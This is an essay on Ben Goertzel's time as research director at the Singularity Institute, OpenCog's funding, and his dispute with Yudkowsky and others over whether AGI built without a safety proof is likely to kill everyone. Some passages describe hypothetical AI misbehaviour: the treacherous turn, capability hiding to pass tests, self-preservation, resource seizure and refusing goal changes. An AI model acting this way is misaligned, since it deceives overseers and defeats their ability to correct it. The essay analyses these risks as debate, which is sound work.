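# Ben Goertzel as Director of Research at the Singularity Institute

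## The appointment and the OpenCog grant, 2000 to 2010

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician by training who has worked in AI companies since the late 1990s, became Director of Research at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2007 and gave up the title by the end of October 2010. The institute was a small American nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins had founded in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. While Goertzel held the title, the institute helped fund OpenCog, his open-source project to build a machine with human-level intelligence. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who built such a machine without a theory of how to make it safe would probably kill everyone.

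Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a system that can learn and reason across the range of tasks that people can. Most AI software of the 2000s did a single job, such as sorting texts or predicting prices. Friendly AI was the institute's term for an AGI designed so that its goals stay good for humans, even as it improves itself. Self-improvement matters because both men took seriously the possibility of a hard takeoff, in which an AI at roughly human level rewrites its own software, gets better at rewriting it, and becomes vastly superhuman too quickly for people to correct anything. In a soft takeoff, the same progress comes gradually. As early as May 2003, Goertzel considered the distinction between hard and soft takeoff the main dividing line, in a message that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard answered on a mailing list (quoted in Hibbard (2003), *SIAI's flawed friendliness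 analysis*). Goertzel contrasted people who expected a gradual approach with those who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, given a radical insight in AI design and a system that then improved itself favorably.

### Webmind, Flare and "we all die"

Yudkowsky did not at first oppose building AGI. From 2000 to 2006 the institute told the US tax authorities that it aimed to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which Issa Rice began. Goertzel was at that time chief technology officer of Webmind, a New York company that was trying to build AGI alongside commercial products. According to his curriculum vitae, he had more than 80 scientists and engineers under him there and helped raise $21 million.

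Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000. The account of the visit comes from Goertzel's *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a hostile response to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky wanted the company to stop, or at least to think very hard about safety. During the same period, Yudkowsky was designing Flare, a programming language specifically for creating AGI, and showed it to him. Goertzel calls this a contradiction and thinks it has persisted ever since.

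His memory of Flare is plausible, though by the Timelines chronology the institute formally launched development of the language only in July 2001, and cancelled it in 2003. He could hardly have seen more than an early design in 2000. The contradiction also looks smaller given the institute's stated purpose, since Yudkowsky wanted AGI to exist and its builders to solve Friendliness first. Yudkowsky did become less confident sometime between 2000 and 2003, when he came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes the lesson he drew, that being the best of the available projects and diligently following the rules of science was no protection against getting killed.

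Goertzel and Yudkowsky were friendly correspondents. In *`friendly AI' research*, a message from about October 2000, Yudkowsky mentioned that Goertzel had read his long design document *Coding a Transhuman AI* and that they had traded comments on SL4, a mailing list about superintelligent AI and related subjects. Their disagreements from this period only partly match their later ones. In *Quasiperiodic Ben-blather*, from January 2001, Goertzel (2001) guessed that AIs might well end up indifferent to humans, even if programmers made the first ones warm and friendly. He nevertheless wrote a blurb for Yudkowsky's 2001 book-length work *Creating Friendly AI* and called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

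By March 2002 Goertzel had a detailed objection. Webmind had shut down, and he was developing a new AGI design, Novamente, at a company of the same name. Yudkowsky had asked him to explain the design's goal system, and Goertzel (2002) replied with a draft book section in *Novamente goal system*.

Goertzel first set out Yudkowsky's proposal that a Friendly AI would have a hierarchy of goals with Friendliness at the top, and would pursue other goals only so far as it believed they served Friendliness. It would also modify itself only in ways it believed served Friendliness, so the modified system would very probably be Friendly too. Goertzel found the worry behind this proposal reasonable and thought that Novamente could imitate the hierarchy. Its programmers would keep feeding activation to a component that represented the goal of Friendliness, and would encourage the system to treat its other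 goals as subgoals.

Goertzel doubted that the arrangement would last. If the AI made a small error while rewriting itself and became slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, its next rewrite would aim at this slightly wrong notion, and the mistake could grow with each round. Even without any mistake, the notion might drift. A second goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change would be very hard to make work, because each concept in such a mind gets its meaning from its relations to all the others, and a substantial rewrite alters many of those relations. Yudkowsky's intuition, as Goertzel understood it, was that an AI capable of sophisticated self-modification would make too few errors of inference for this to happen. Goertzel was less sure. He thought it quite possible that only continual contact with Friendly people could keep the AI's notion close to theirs, much as members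 of a culture keep each other's concepts in line, and he conceded that even this might not work.

Goertzel doubted in 2002 that a safety scheme would hold, but he kept developing AI, though a lack of money nearly stopped him. In *Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Goertzel (2004) complained in December 2004 that funding Novamente through small consulting projects was far too slow, and relayed an appeal for $80,000 from a nonprofit connected with the project. The money was meant to fund one milestone by the end of 2005, a Novamente system that controlled an agent in a simulated world, where it would handle objects and converse with other agents.

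Yudkowsky's best-known judgement of the project followed within weeks. In January 2005, according to a later quotation of the message, he wrote: "And if Novamente should ever cross the finish line, we all die." He added that if he did not believe this, he would be working for Goertzel that instant. The remark was blunt but conditional, and Yudkowsky gave no odds in it that Novamente would come close to succeeding. He made it about two years before Goertzel's appointment.

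In another message that month, *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky (2005) asked for a tested model of the AI that assigned essentially all of its probability to Friendly outcomes, given the system's starting code and data and assuming that the chips worked as their designer said. Novamente had no such model. Goertzel had written in 2002 that he and his colleagues were very far from understanding the system's dynamics well enough to settle such questions.

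Yudkowsky still contributed a chapter to *Artificial General Intelligence*, the collection that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin and that, in Goertzel's view, made the term widely known. Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while bibliographies usually give 2007. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of his chapter, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", in April 2002, and it is a poor guide to what he believed when Goertzel joined the institute. In *strong and weakly self improving processes*, Yudkowsky (2006) told a reader in July 2006 who had enjoyed the chapter that many of his opinions had changed since, but that he still thought it a decent hypothesis about how human intelligence evolved.

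### The appointment in 2007

By the time it appointed Goertzel, the institute had grown beyond its founders. Tyler Emerson had been its executive director since March 2004. Under him it moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a donor and started the Singularity Summit, an annual public conference on the prospect of superhuman machine intelligence. Brandon Reinhart, an outsider who reviewed the institute's tax filings before deciding whether to donate, found three large gifts in 2007 totaling $323,000, including $125,000 from Thiel (Reinhart 2011, *SIAI—An Examination*).

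Timelines dates the appointment to 2007 and gives no month. Press coverage does not narrow the date. Reason (2007), reporting on that September's Summit, called him only "Novamente's Ben Goertzel", which he would have been whether or not he had been appointed by then. In his essay against Yudkowsky and Soares, Goertzel recalls being head of research for a period "in the early aughts". That is several years too early and conflicts with everything written closer to the time.

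Goertzel was responsible for overseeing the direction of the institute's research division, according to an undated biography on the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel* page. He also ran two companies. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from between March 2008 and March 2009, lists him first as chief executive and chief scientist of Novamente, then as chief executive of the bioinformatics firm Biomind, and last as the institute's Director of Research. Novamente had more than 20 people in September 2008, according to Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008), and its past and present clients included the defense contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control. The work history in Goertzel's later curriculum vitae does not mention the institute, though it includes a year at Virginia Tech.

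### OpenCog's money, code and students

OpenCog began in 2008 with a grant from the institute and software and designs from 2001 to 2007 that Novamente donated. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) writes that the two organizations "seed-funded" the project together and that the institute's help was instrumental in starting it. Like Novamente, OpenCog aimed to build AGI by combining several kinds of learning and reasoning in one system, but now anyone could read the code and work on it.

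No figure for the size of the grant has been found. Reinhart found that 2008 was the only year from 2002 to 2009 in which the institute spent more than it took in, and guessed that it was using up a surplus from 2007. His analysis does not connect the deficit with the OpenCog grant, and the institute had other activities that year, including a Summit and a new summer intern program. He does not include OpenCog in his list of milestones for 2008, though he warns that the list is incomplete.

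Google funded 11 students in the summer of 2008 through Google Summer of Code, a program that pays students to work on open-source software. Timelines assigns all of them to OpenCog, but Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) divides them between OpenCog and a sister project, OpenBiomind, which made tools for analyzing biological data. Two of the four student projects described in the 2008 report belonged to OpenBiomind.

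The other two show that OpenCog was still some distance from a finished AGI in its first year. Filip Maric rebuilt the core of the link parser, which worked out the grammar of English sentences for OpenCog. The new version turned parsing into a logic problem for a solver, which looked for a combination of true and false values that satisfied all the constraints at once. It found the best parses faster than the old method but still needed a couple of months' work. Cesar Maracondes spent the summer moving Probabilistic Logic Networks, a system for reasoning under uncertainty, from a proprietary codebase (presumably Novamente's) into OpenCog, and had to resolve numerous design problems. This system was central to the long-term plan, but students were still porting it.

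The institute stopped being a significant backer, and OpenCog found others. In another October 2010 post, Goertzel (2010) reported that he had almost certainly secured two years of funding for a handful of full-time people. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China were using OpenCog to control robots, and Novamente could still pay for a little work through its commercial projects. The two-year funding was probably the Hong Kong government grant listed in his curriculum vitae for 2010 to 2012, which paid seven programmers to create video game characters controlled by OpenCog.

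### Vassar's presidency and the end of the title

Emerson left early in 2009, and on February 16 Michael Vassar introduced himself as the institute's president. According to Goertzel, the link between the institute and OpenCog "diminished substantially" with this change of leadership, and the institute later decided that the project was no longer within its focus.

In 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a community blog about rationality that also became a place to recruit, and the institute set up a Visiting Fellows program for students. Reinhart reproduces a list of the institute's papers and talks from that year. Carl Shulman wrote about arms control and intelligence explosions and, with co-authors, about machine ethics. Anna Salamon spoke about long-term forecasting. Judging by the titles, only one item concerned practical ways to build an AGI: Goertzel's talk at the Singularity Summit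 in New York on October 3 and 4, "Pathways to Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence". The list still gives his title as the institute's Director of Research.

The New Atlantis (2009) reported that Goertzel said in that talk that he had given a 2006 talk titled "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now had seven years left. The ten-year timeline depended on people really trying.

The October 2009 talk is the last firmly dated evidence that Goertzel held the title. In a post dated October 29, 2010, he described himself as an adviser to the institute and explained that he had dropped the directorship "after a bit of delay" once OpenCog fell outside its focus. He did not say when. Timelines has him stepping down in 2010 but relies on the same post, so the year is only a reasonable inference. No biography found from the first nine months of 2010 narrows the gap. *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial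 General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source* (Dambrot, 2011) still listed him as an adviser in June 2011.

### The mission statements

The institute also changed its stated purpose around when Goertzel arrived, and again around when he left. American nonprofits state their main purpose each year on a tax return, Form 990, and Timelines quotes the successive versions. The wording for 2007 to 2009 begins with the aim to "develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". It also lists support for novel research and for a research community focused on AGI as well as on "Safe and Friendly" AI. The earlier version did not mention a research community or use the term AGI.

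That second aim was very close to what Goertzel was already doing. He had chaired a workshop on AGI in 2006, helped organize the first full AGI conference in Memphis in March 2008, and chaired the next one a year later. An institute with him as research director would naturally write such a sentence, although who drafted it is unknown.

In 2010 the institute's first stated aim became to develop "the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The aims still included a research community, but its subject had narrowed to "safe Artificial General Intelligence", and a new clause committed the institute to improving humanity's chances of surviving future technology in general. Every version since 2000 had specified an AI that was safe or Friendly. But until 2009 the institute had said that it would create or develop the AI, and from 2010 it put the theory first, though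 "particulars" left some room for building one. OpenCog fitted the earlier wording much better, because it had code and programmers but no safety theory of the kind Yudkowsky wanted.

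## Is AGI built without a safety proof likely to kill everyone?

In his post of October 29, 2010, Goertzel called the institute's central worry the Scary Idea. He defined it as the claim that progress toward advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case and that a hard takeoff was possible, but he disputed that extinction was "highly likely". He thought nanotechnology, biotechnology and narrower kinds of AI could also kill everyone.

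Goertzel had not found a clear argument for the Scary Idea anywhere, so he assembled one himself from what he had heard and read around the institute. It has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may quickly diverge into something with little respect for them.
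3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce an AGI that does not respect humans' right to exist.

He thought the first premise was reasonably plausible and agreed much less with the other three. He worded the premises himself, but people at the institute had published something close to each.

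### Minds picked at random

The first premise goes back to Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*. Yudkowsky pictured humanity as a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, and thought that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He warned against generalizing about all possible minds, because if a trillion bits are enough to specify a mind, there are about two to the trillionth power possible minds, and a claim about every one has that many chances to be false.

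This is a good reason not to assume that any sufficiently intelligent mind would be kind. Goertzel raised that possibility in 2010, when he wondered whether intelligence tends to bring a sense of connectedness with the universe, but he was no more certain of it than of its opposite. But the size of the space does not show how likely a particular project is to build an indifferent mind, because that depends on how the project chooses its design. Yudkowsky himself urged readers to ask what follows from a mind's particular makeup.

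Goertzel pressed the point in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. He recalled that Anna Salamon had told a class at Rutgers University in 2010 that a superhuman AGI without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she gave the argument about random minds. Goertzel replied that nobody wanted to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI a Friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like architecture, and raise it caringly as part of society. According to him, Salamon retreated to the far weaker claim that the risk was not zero and that the stakes justified great care.

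Kaj Sotala, who was doing other paid work for the institute, thought this complaint valid and tried to supply the missing argument in a March 2012 draft, *Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*. He assumed the AGI that Goertzel had described, including its caring upbringing, and still concluded that there was a very large chance it would be unFriendly. He argued that an AGI's goals depend on its concepts, and that human behavior is consistent with many slightly different versions of any concept. Without the biases that humans bring to learning, the AGI would most likely learn the wrong version, and its makers could not simply inspect its concepts to check. Sotala thought that even a different concept of time might lead an otherwise well-informed AGI to destroy humanity.

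One commenter objected that a superhuman intelligence would surely work out what its makers meant by "Make people happy." Sotala answered that an AGI does not interpret its programming, because the AGI is the programming. People do not stop feeling hungry when they conclude that hunger no longer serves evolution's purposes, and an AGI could likewise understand its makers' intentions perfectly and not care. This reply is convincing, and it does not assume that the AGI has a random mind, but it shows only that understanding those intentions is not enough to make an AGI follow them. How often a well-raised AGI would end up with a catastrophic error in its concepts is still a matter of judgement.

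### Fragile values

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had almost every human value but lacked boredom. It might replay a single highly optimized experience until the end of time. Another mind might want the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had actually done so. Yudkowsky concluded that losing just one of several such values could make the future worthless. He wrote that the full defense of this claim relied on 75% of his posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, which he did not try to summarize, so Goertzel had reason to complain that the argument was hard to find.

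Goertzel doubted that human value was particularly fragile, because it has changed throughout history and already takes many forms. But all of that variation occurred among humans, who share a brain architecture and get bored. In the institute's 2010 overview, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues also treated moral change as progress, and noted that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. But they thought most random changes to values would make things worse. Humans judge changes to their values by their other values, which an AGI might lack.

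Goertzel's summary of the premise is also slightly inaccurate. He describes an AGI that starts with roughly human values and then diverges from them, but the minds in Yudkowsky's examples lack some human value from the start and faithfully pursue the rest. They ruin the future only because they control it. If people could still correct the AGI, a missing value would be a serious fault that they might notice and repair, so the second premise is frightening only if the third is also true.

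*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) illustrates how hard it is to state human values by imagining a genie that enforces any moral theory literally and everywhere. If the theory is that suffering should be minimized, the genie painlessly kills all humans. If the theory is that pleasure should be maximized, the genie fills the universe with tiny minds that each run an endless loop of the most pleasurable experience.

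Goertzel came to accept part of this. Goertzel (2015) reviewed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and a collection of Yudkowsky's posts. He called Yudkowsky's argument for fragility elegant, but thought it counted against simplistic designs that give an AI an explicit formula to maximize. He thought an AI that absorbed human values implicitly, by living among people, might avoid the problem, though he conceded that it could still learn the wrong lessons.

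*Complexity of value*, an article on LessWrong, gives a reason to expect an AI to learn the wrong lessons. An AI that learns to find the truth about many different problems should acquire a general skill that carries over to new ones. But if values have no comparably simple core, an AI that has learned to act well in three kinds of situation may act badly in a fourth that is very different. A superintelligence would presumably face many situations unlike anything in its upbringing, so Goertzel's proposal would have to overcome this problem.

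### The speed of a takeoff

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that each improvement makes a self-improving AI better at finding the next one, but that the easiest improvements come first. They admitted that the speed of improvement was hard to estimate, but gave several reasons to expect it to be high. They thought powerful AI mainly required better software. If computers kept improving in the meantime, whoever wrote that software might immediately be able to run many copies at high speed. They also argued that humans, as the first species able to build a technological civilization, may be the least intelligent species that could, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level.

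Goertzel would not put odds on a hard takeoff. He thought it very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a very intelligent human, and he expected progress to that point to be somewhat gradual. This partly matches the institute's view, since the rapid phase in the overview also began with an AI that could do AI research about as well as humans. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AGI in 2029 and a world-transforming event in 2045. In 2015 Goertzel predicted that the gap between the two would be significantly less than 16 years.

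Goertzel and Yudkowsky disagreed more about how much warning the gradual phase would give. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought an unsafe AI might pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, so that people wouldn't destroy it before it achieved its goals. Bostrom later called this the treacherous turn. Goertzel agreed that it couldn't be ruled out but saw no reason to think it especially likely, and he suggested looking for it in experiments with AIs below human level. Such experiments could show when the tendency arises. Finding no sign of it would be weaker evidence about a much more capable system, because the hypothesis is that the AI behaves well while it is weak.

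In the later essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that an AGI could learn from much less evidence than humans need, and that nothing guarantees events will move slowly enough for people to react easily. This is a good answer to anyone who simply assumes a slow takeoff, but the third premise needs the probability of a fast one, which this argument does not give.

### Indifference and resources

Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that if a takeoff produced an AGI that did not care about humans, it could harm them for resources, without hating them. Humans need energy to survive, and a superintelligence could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for something else.

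In 2010 Goertzel had no strong sense of how likely an apparently Friendly AGI was to turn out well after a hard takeoff. He thought it would depend on features of the AGI that researchers had yet to identify, and he worried much more about nasty humans using early AGIs for destruction. In 2015 he suggested that sufficiently advanced AGIs might occupy themselves somewhere undetectable to humans and leave humanity alone. He wrote that people could not know whether this would happen, any more than ants can predict whether a human civilization moving onto a new continent will destroy their colonies. The comparison is not very reassuring, because construction can destroy an ant colony even if the ants cannot predict it.

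Goertzel had a more substantial objection to the idea that AIs with very different goals would all seek resources and self-preservation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued for this in 2008, and Goertzel took the argument to be evolutionary, so that it applied only if many separate AIs competed. He doubted that they would, and thought that if they did, the winners might be AIs that did not care about preserving themselves and were free to create more powerful successors of any kind. But the institute's overview also contains an argument that does not involve competition. Almost any goal is harder for an AI to achieve if it no longer exists, whether or not it has rivals. To reject this argument, Goertzel would have to deny that advanced AIs pursue goals in this sense, and he increasingly did.

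By the 2015 article, he had moved much closer to the institute's views on everything else. He listed six core tenets of Yudkowsky and Bostrom and tended to agree with four, including that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would probably end up with different ones if it could modify itself freely. He partly agreed with the fifth, that a self-modifying superintelligence would most likely pursue goals with little resemblance to human values. He mainly rejected the sixth, that this would quite likely end the human race. His position therefore depends heavily on the hope that a superintelligence with alien goals would let humans live. It also makes a caring upbringing a weaker safeguard, because the AGI may not keep the values that people taught it.

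### From "possible" to "likely"

Even if all four premises are true, they do not quite establish the Scary Idea. The probability of disaster by this route is the probability of a hard takeoff multiplied by the probability that such a takeoff goes badly. If, for illustration, "fairly likely" means 60% and "highly likely" means 90%, the product is 54%, which is appalling but well short of "almost sure". With 20% and 50% instead, it is 10%. Near-certainty would require either a nearly certain takeoff or an additional, slower route to extinction. Neither Goertzel nor the institute's overview gave figures.

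The overview claimed only that a broad range of AI designs "could cause human extinction", and said that its purpose was not to predict whether the outcome would be good or bad. Muehlhauser and Salamon, in a paper mentioned in the dialogue, likewise claimed that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value. Goertzel found this almost obvious, but complained that people from the institute told him something much more extreme in person. He asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was an intuition without a rigorous argument.

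Muehlhauser conceded publicly that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute and that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it, at least not to his satisfaction. He planned to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the reasoning.

A 2016 reply to Yudkowsky in Econlib identified the same gap. It accepted that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice", but only because governments would deliberately create some that way. It argued that the lack of any guarantee that an AI would be nice was a flimsy reason to worry more.

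The lack of an argument for "likely" does not make extinction unlikely, and Goertzel's uncertainty is compatible with a risk most people would find intolerable. He answered that abandoning AGI would also lead to deaths, because AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies. In 2015 he put the odds of AGI killing everyone at "not that high" and the odds of it saving people from terrorists with advanced weapons at "pretty high". He acknowledged that these estimates were subjective, and they have no firmer basis than the ones he criticized.

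### The Mickey Mouse goal

Much of the 2012 dialogue concerned a machine whose goal is to reshape every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Goertzel and Muehlhauser both defined intelligence roughly as the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are, but Goertzel felt that this goal was stupid and "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser replied that it was not stupid under either of their definitions, and he thought a vastly superhuman machine with that goal would be unlikely to decide to change it.

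The overview explains why with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. Similarly, a Mickey Mouse maximizer would refuse to become kinder, because a kinder machine would make fewer Mickey Mouses. The argument assumes that the machine has a definite goal and can correctly predict how changing itself would affect that goal.

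Goertzel attacked the first assumption. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so any real intelligence would also run on implicit processes that interact with the world in complicated ways, and its goals might naturally drift. He roughly defined a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact flexibly with the universe and change its top-level goals based on experience. He admitted he had no rigorous argument and pointed out that the institute had none for the possibility of such a machine either.

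Goertzel's definition doesn't answer Muehlhauser's question, because it describes a system already willing to revise its top-level goals, and Muehlhauser had asked about one that judges every revision by its current goal. Goertzel's doubt that anyone could build the second kind is reasonable. But a system whose goals drift away from Mickey Mouse need not come to value human welfare, and Goertzel gave no reason beyond intuition to expect that it would.

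*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* also objects that it seems strange to call an AI superintelligent if it plans to make everyone happy by forcibly rewiring their brains, since most people would take the same proposal from a person as a sign of insanity. Muehlhauser and Helm had tried to avoid this dispute by writing instead about a "machine superoptimizer", which is simply very good at achieving its goals. Such a machine would be just as dangerous if people refused to call it intelligent.

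### Bostrom, Soares and "everyone dies"

In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom among the thinkers who knew the institute's views and did not accept the Scary Idea. By 2015 he considered Bostrom's book the most rigorous presentation of the idea so far, though he thought its arguments were no stronger than the institute's. He noted that Bostrom never quite wrote that AGI developed through ordinary science and engineering would probably kill everyone. Bostrom titled one chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", but Goertzel thought it showed only that doom was plausible.

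Goertzel mainly objected to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it could ultimately want. He answered that thermodynamics also allows, in principle, a person's head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken with a passion for the writings of Chairman Mao. He wanted to know which goals the minds that people actually build are likely to have. His objection is fair against anyone who derives a probability from the thesis. But the thesis is still a useful reply to people who expect intelligence to guarantee good values, and Goertzel sometimes came close to expecting that.

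He came closest in October 2025, in his response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Goertzel argued that certain kinds of minds naturally develop certain kinds of values. Mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be more compassionate, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. He said large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, seemed to show a limited version of the same link. He added that developers can meaningfully influence the models' behavior through training, which he took as a hint that AIs can learn values.

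The animal comparison is weak evidence about machines. In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm responded to a similar argument from the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who suggested that machines may become more moral than humans, partly because criminality falls as IQ rises. They replied that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ or with the human minds and societies that might explain the correlation. Goertzel himself had accused Bostrom and Omohundro of projecting the drives of evolved animals onto AIs, and the same criticism applies to projecting animals' compassion onto them.

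The evidence from language models is more relevant because it concerns actual AI systems. It shows that training shapes what a model does, which weakens arguments based on randomly chosen minds. It does not settle whether a model's good behavior would continue in unfamiliar situations or in a much more powerful system. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that good test results can mislead. In a passage quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics*, they write that nobody knows when an AI will realize that it has an incentive to appear less capable than it is.

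In his 2025 post, Goertzel again objects that nobody will pick a mind at random, but by then his opponents no longer needed the argument about random minds. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity*, for example, starts from the methods developers use and argues that disaster is likely by default if those methods lead directly to powerful enough AI and nobody takes specific countermeasures. To answer this argument, Goertzel would have to show that training or upbringing produces the right values reliably enough, but he says only that better architectures and wider participation make good outcomes more likely.

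He also overstates what the book claims. He accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of "treating beneficial AGI as impossible", but a reader pointed out under the post that they predict extinction from a superintelligence made with anything remotely like current technology. That covers fewer designs than the Scary Idea of 2010, which applied to every design without a safety proof, but "everyone dies" is a more severe prediction because it allows no chance of a lucky escape. The restriction matters for Goertzel because he writes that Hyperon, the AGI system his team is building, is very different from large language models. He could therefore accept the book's central prediction and still think his own project worth pursuing, but he would have to argue that Hyperon differs in the ways that make current methods dangerous.

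## Safety by proof or by experiment with early systems

Anyone who expects an early AGI to take off before its makers understand its faults should work out on paper what would make it safe before building one. Someone who thinks such a takeoff unlikely has reason to build an early system first, because it would be the best available evidence about how AGIs behave. According to Goertzel, the institute's own research group was doing no practical AGI work in October 2010 because of the fear of an early takeoff, whereas OpenCog was almost entirely practical AGI work.

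### OpenCog in 2008 and 2009

In January 2008 the institute began paying a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt, to work on OpenCog, according to *The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki. The project's long-term goal was "acceleration of the development of beneficial AGI", which included developing tools and protocols for AGI safety. The institute's researchers also wanted such tools, but they wanted them developed before AGI development was accelerated.

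*OpenCog pre-1.0* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2009) compares OpenCog to an operating system. Its AtomSpace stored knowledge in the computer's memory as a network of concepts and the relations between them. Its CogServer ran learning and reasoning programs as plug-ins and scheduled their work. Because the plug-ins shared one AtomSpace, each could use what the others had found.

One plug-in was Probabilistic Logic Networks, or PLN, in which every statement has a truth value made of two numbers. The strength estimates how often the statement holds, and the confidence reflects the amount of evidence for that estimate. Suppose OpenCog controls a virtual pet and has learned that 80% of the objects in a garden are balls and that 90% of balls roll. It also knows that balls make up 20% of all objects in its world and that 30% of all objects roll, but it has no data on how many of the garden's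 objects roll.

Rolling balls are therefore 18% of all objects (0.2 × 0.9), so the other 12% that roll are not balls. Since 80% of all objects are not balls, 15% of non-balls roll (0.12 ÷ 0.8). PLN's deduction rule assumes that being in the garden makes no further difference and adds up the two cases:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75

The statement "objects in the garden roll" gets a strength of 0.75. A common formula for the confidence of an observed statement is n ÷ (n + k), where n is the number of observations and k is a constant. If k is 10, ten observations give a confidence of 0.5 and ninety give 0.9. The conclusion should have a lower confidence than the observations behind it, because it also depends on the assumption about the garden. If someone has glued the garden's balls to the ground, the conclusion is wrong, and the pet can find this out only by pushing a ball.

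Another plug-in, MOSES, evolved small programs by generating many candidates, scoring them on a task and building new candidates from the best. The OpenCogPrime design was supposed to combine all these parts into an AGI.

### The case for theory first

This was uncomfortably close to what Yudkowsky had warned against in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The paper listed several ways to wipe out the human species, which he considered an easier problem than Friendly AI. One was to combine a few things that work, without necessarily understanding why, into a system that improves itself. Another was to build a probabilistic, self-modifying system with no fixed goal, such as one based on directed evolution. The resemblance is only partial, since OpenCog's developers understood PLN and MOSES individually and MOSES did not evolve the whole system. But the developers had no theory of what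 the combination would do once it could rewrite itself.

Yudkowsky also thought that faster computers would make it easier to build a dangerous AI by blind trial and error but would not help at all with Friendliness. Theorists therefore had to work out Friendliness before someone built such an AI, and a project like OpenCog could leave them less time.

Experiments might also miss the worst faults. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI trained to make humans smile, which might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, so it would seem helpful to an experimenter.

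The argument requires an early system capable of taking off. *Safe Baby AGI* (2015) points out that explosive growth would require more or better hardware, software, knowledge or skill, and argues that nobody can say much about an AGI's behavior until they can study one. A robot toddler in a laboratory would be short of all four. But this is less reassuring about its successors, because an experimental program keeps making its systems more capable. Goertzel's approach depends on researchers noticing in time that the next system might be able to improve itself.

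### Objections to a proof

Goertzel doubted that the theorists would ever get their proof. In *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI*, a March 2010 blog post in which he called Yudkowsky his colleague at the institute, he argued that any proof about an AI's effects on the world relies on current physics, which may change. Physicists in the 1800s, for example, could have proved nuclear weapons impossible from the laws they knew.

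Yudkowsky replied under the post that Goertzel was arguing against "a bit of a strawman". Yudkowsky wanted a proof only about the AI's own cognitive processes, inside the highly deterministic environment of a computer chip. The proof would show that the AI tries to maximize a particular goal given its beliefs, and that it preserves this property whenever it modifies itself. Goertzel revised the post to distinguish an internally Friendly AI from a physically Friendly one, but thought the connection between them remained unclear. His example was that aliens might annihilate any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1000. He repeated the example in October with a threshold of 333.

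The aliens are a poor objection, because they would threaten OpenCog just as much. The distinction is still useful in ordinary cases, since an AI that provably pursues the right goal given its beliefs can do great harm if its beliefs are wrong. Yudkowsky's proof would rule out goal drift, the problem Goertzel had raised in 2002, but not other kinds of failure.

Goertzel also objected that a proof needs a mathematically precise goal, and that nobody knows how to define "safety" or "Friendliness" that precisely. He favored giving an AI a caring upbringing instead, which does not lend itself to guarantees. Yudkowsky had a similar worry. In 2004 he said that keeping a goal fixed in a self-modifying AI was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was designing a framework for a goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity.

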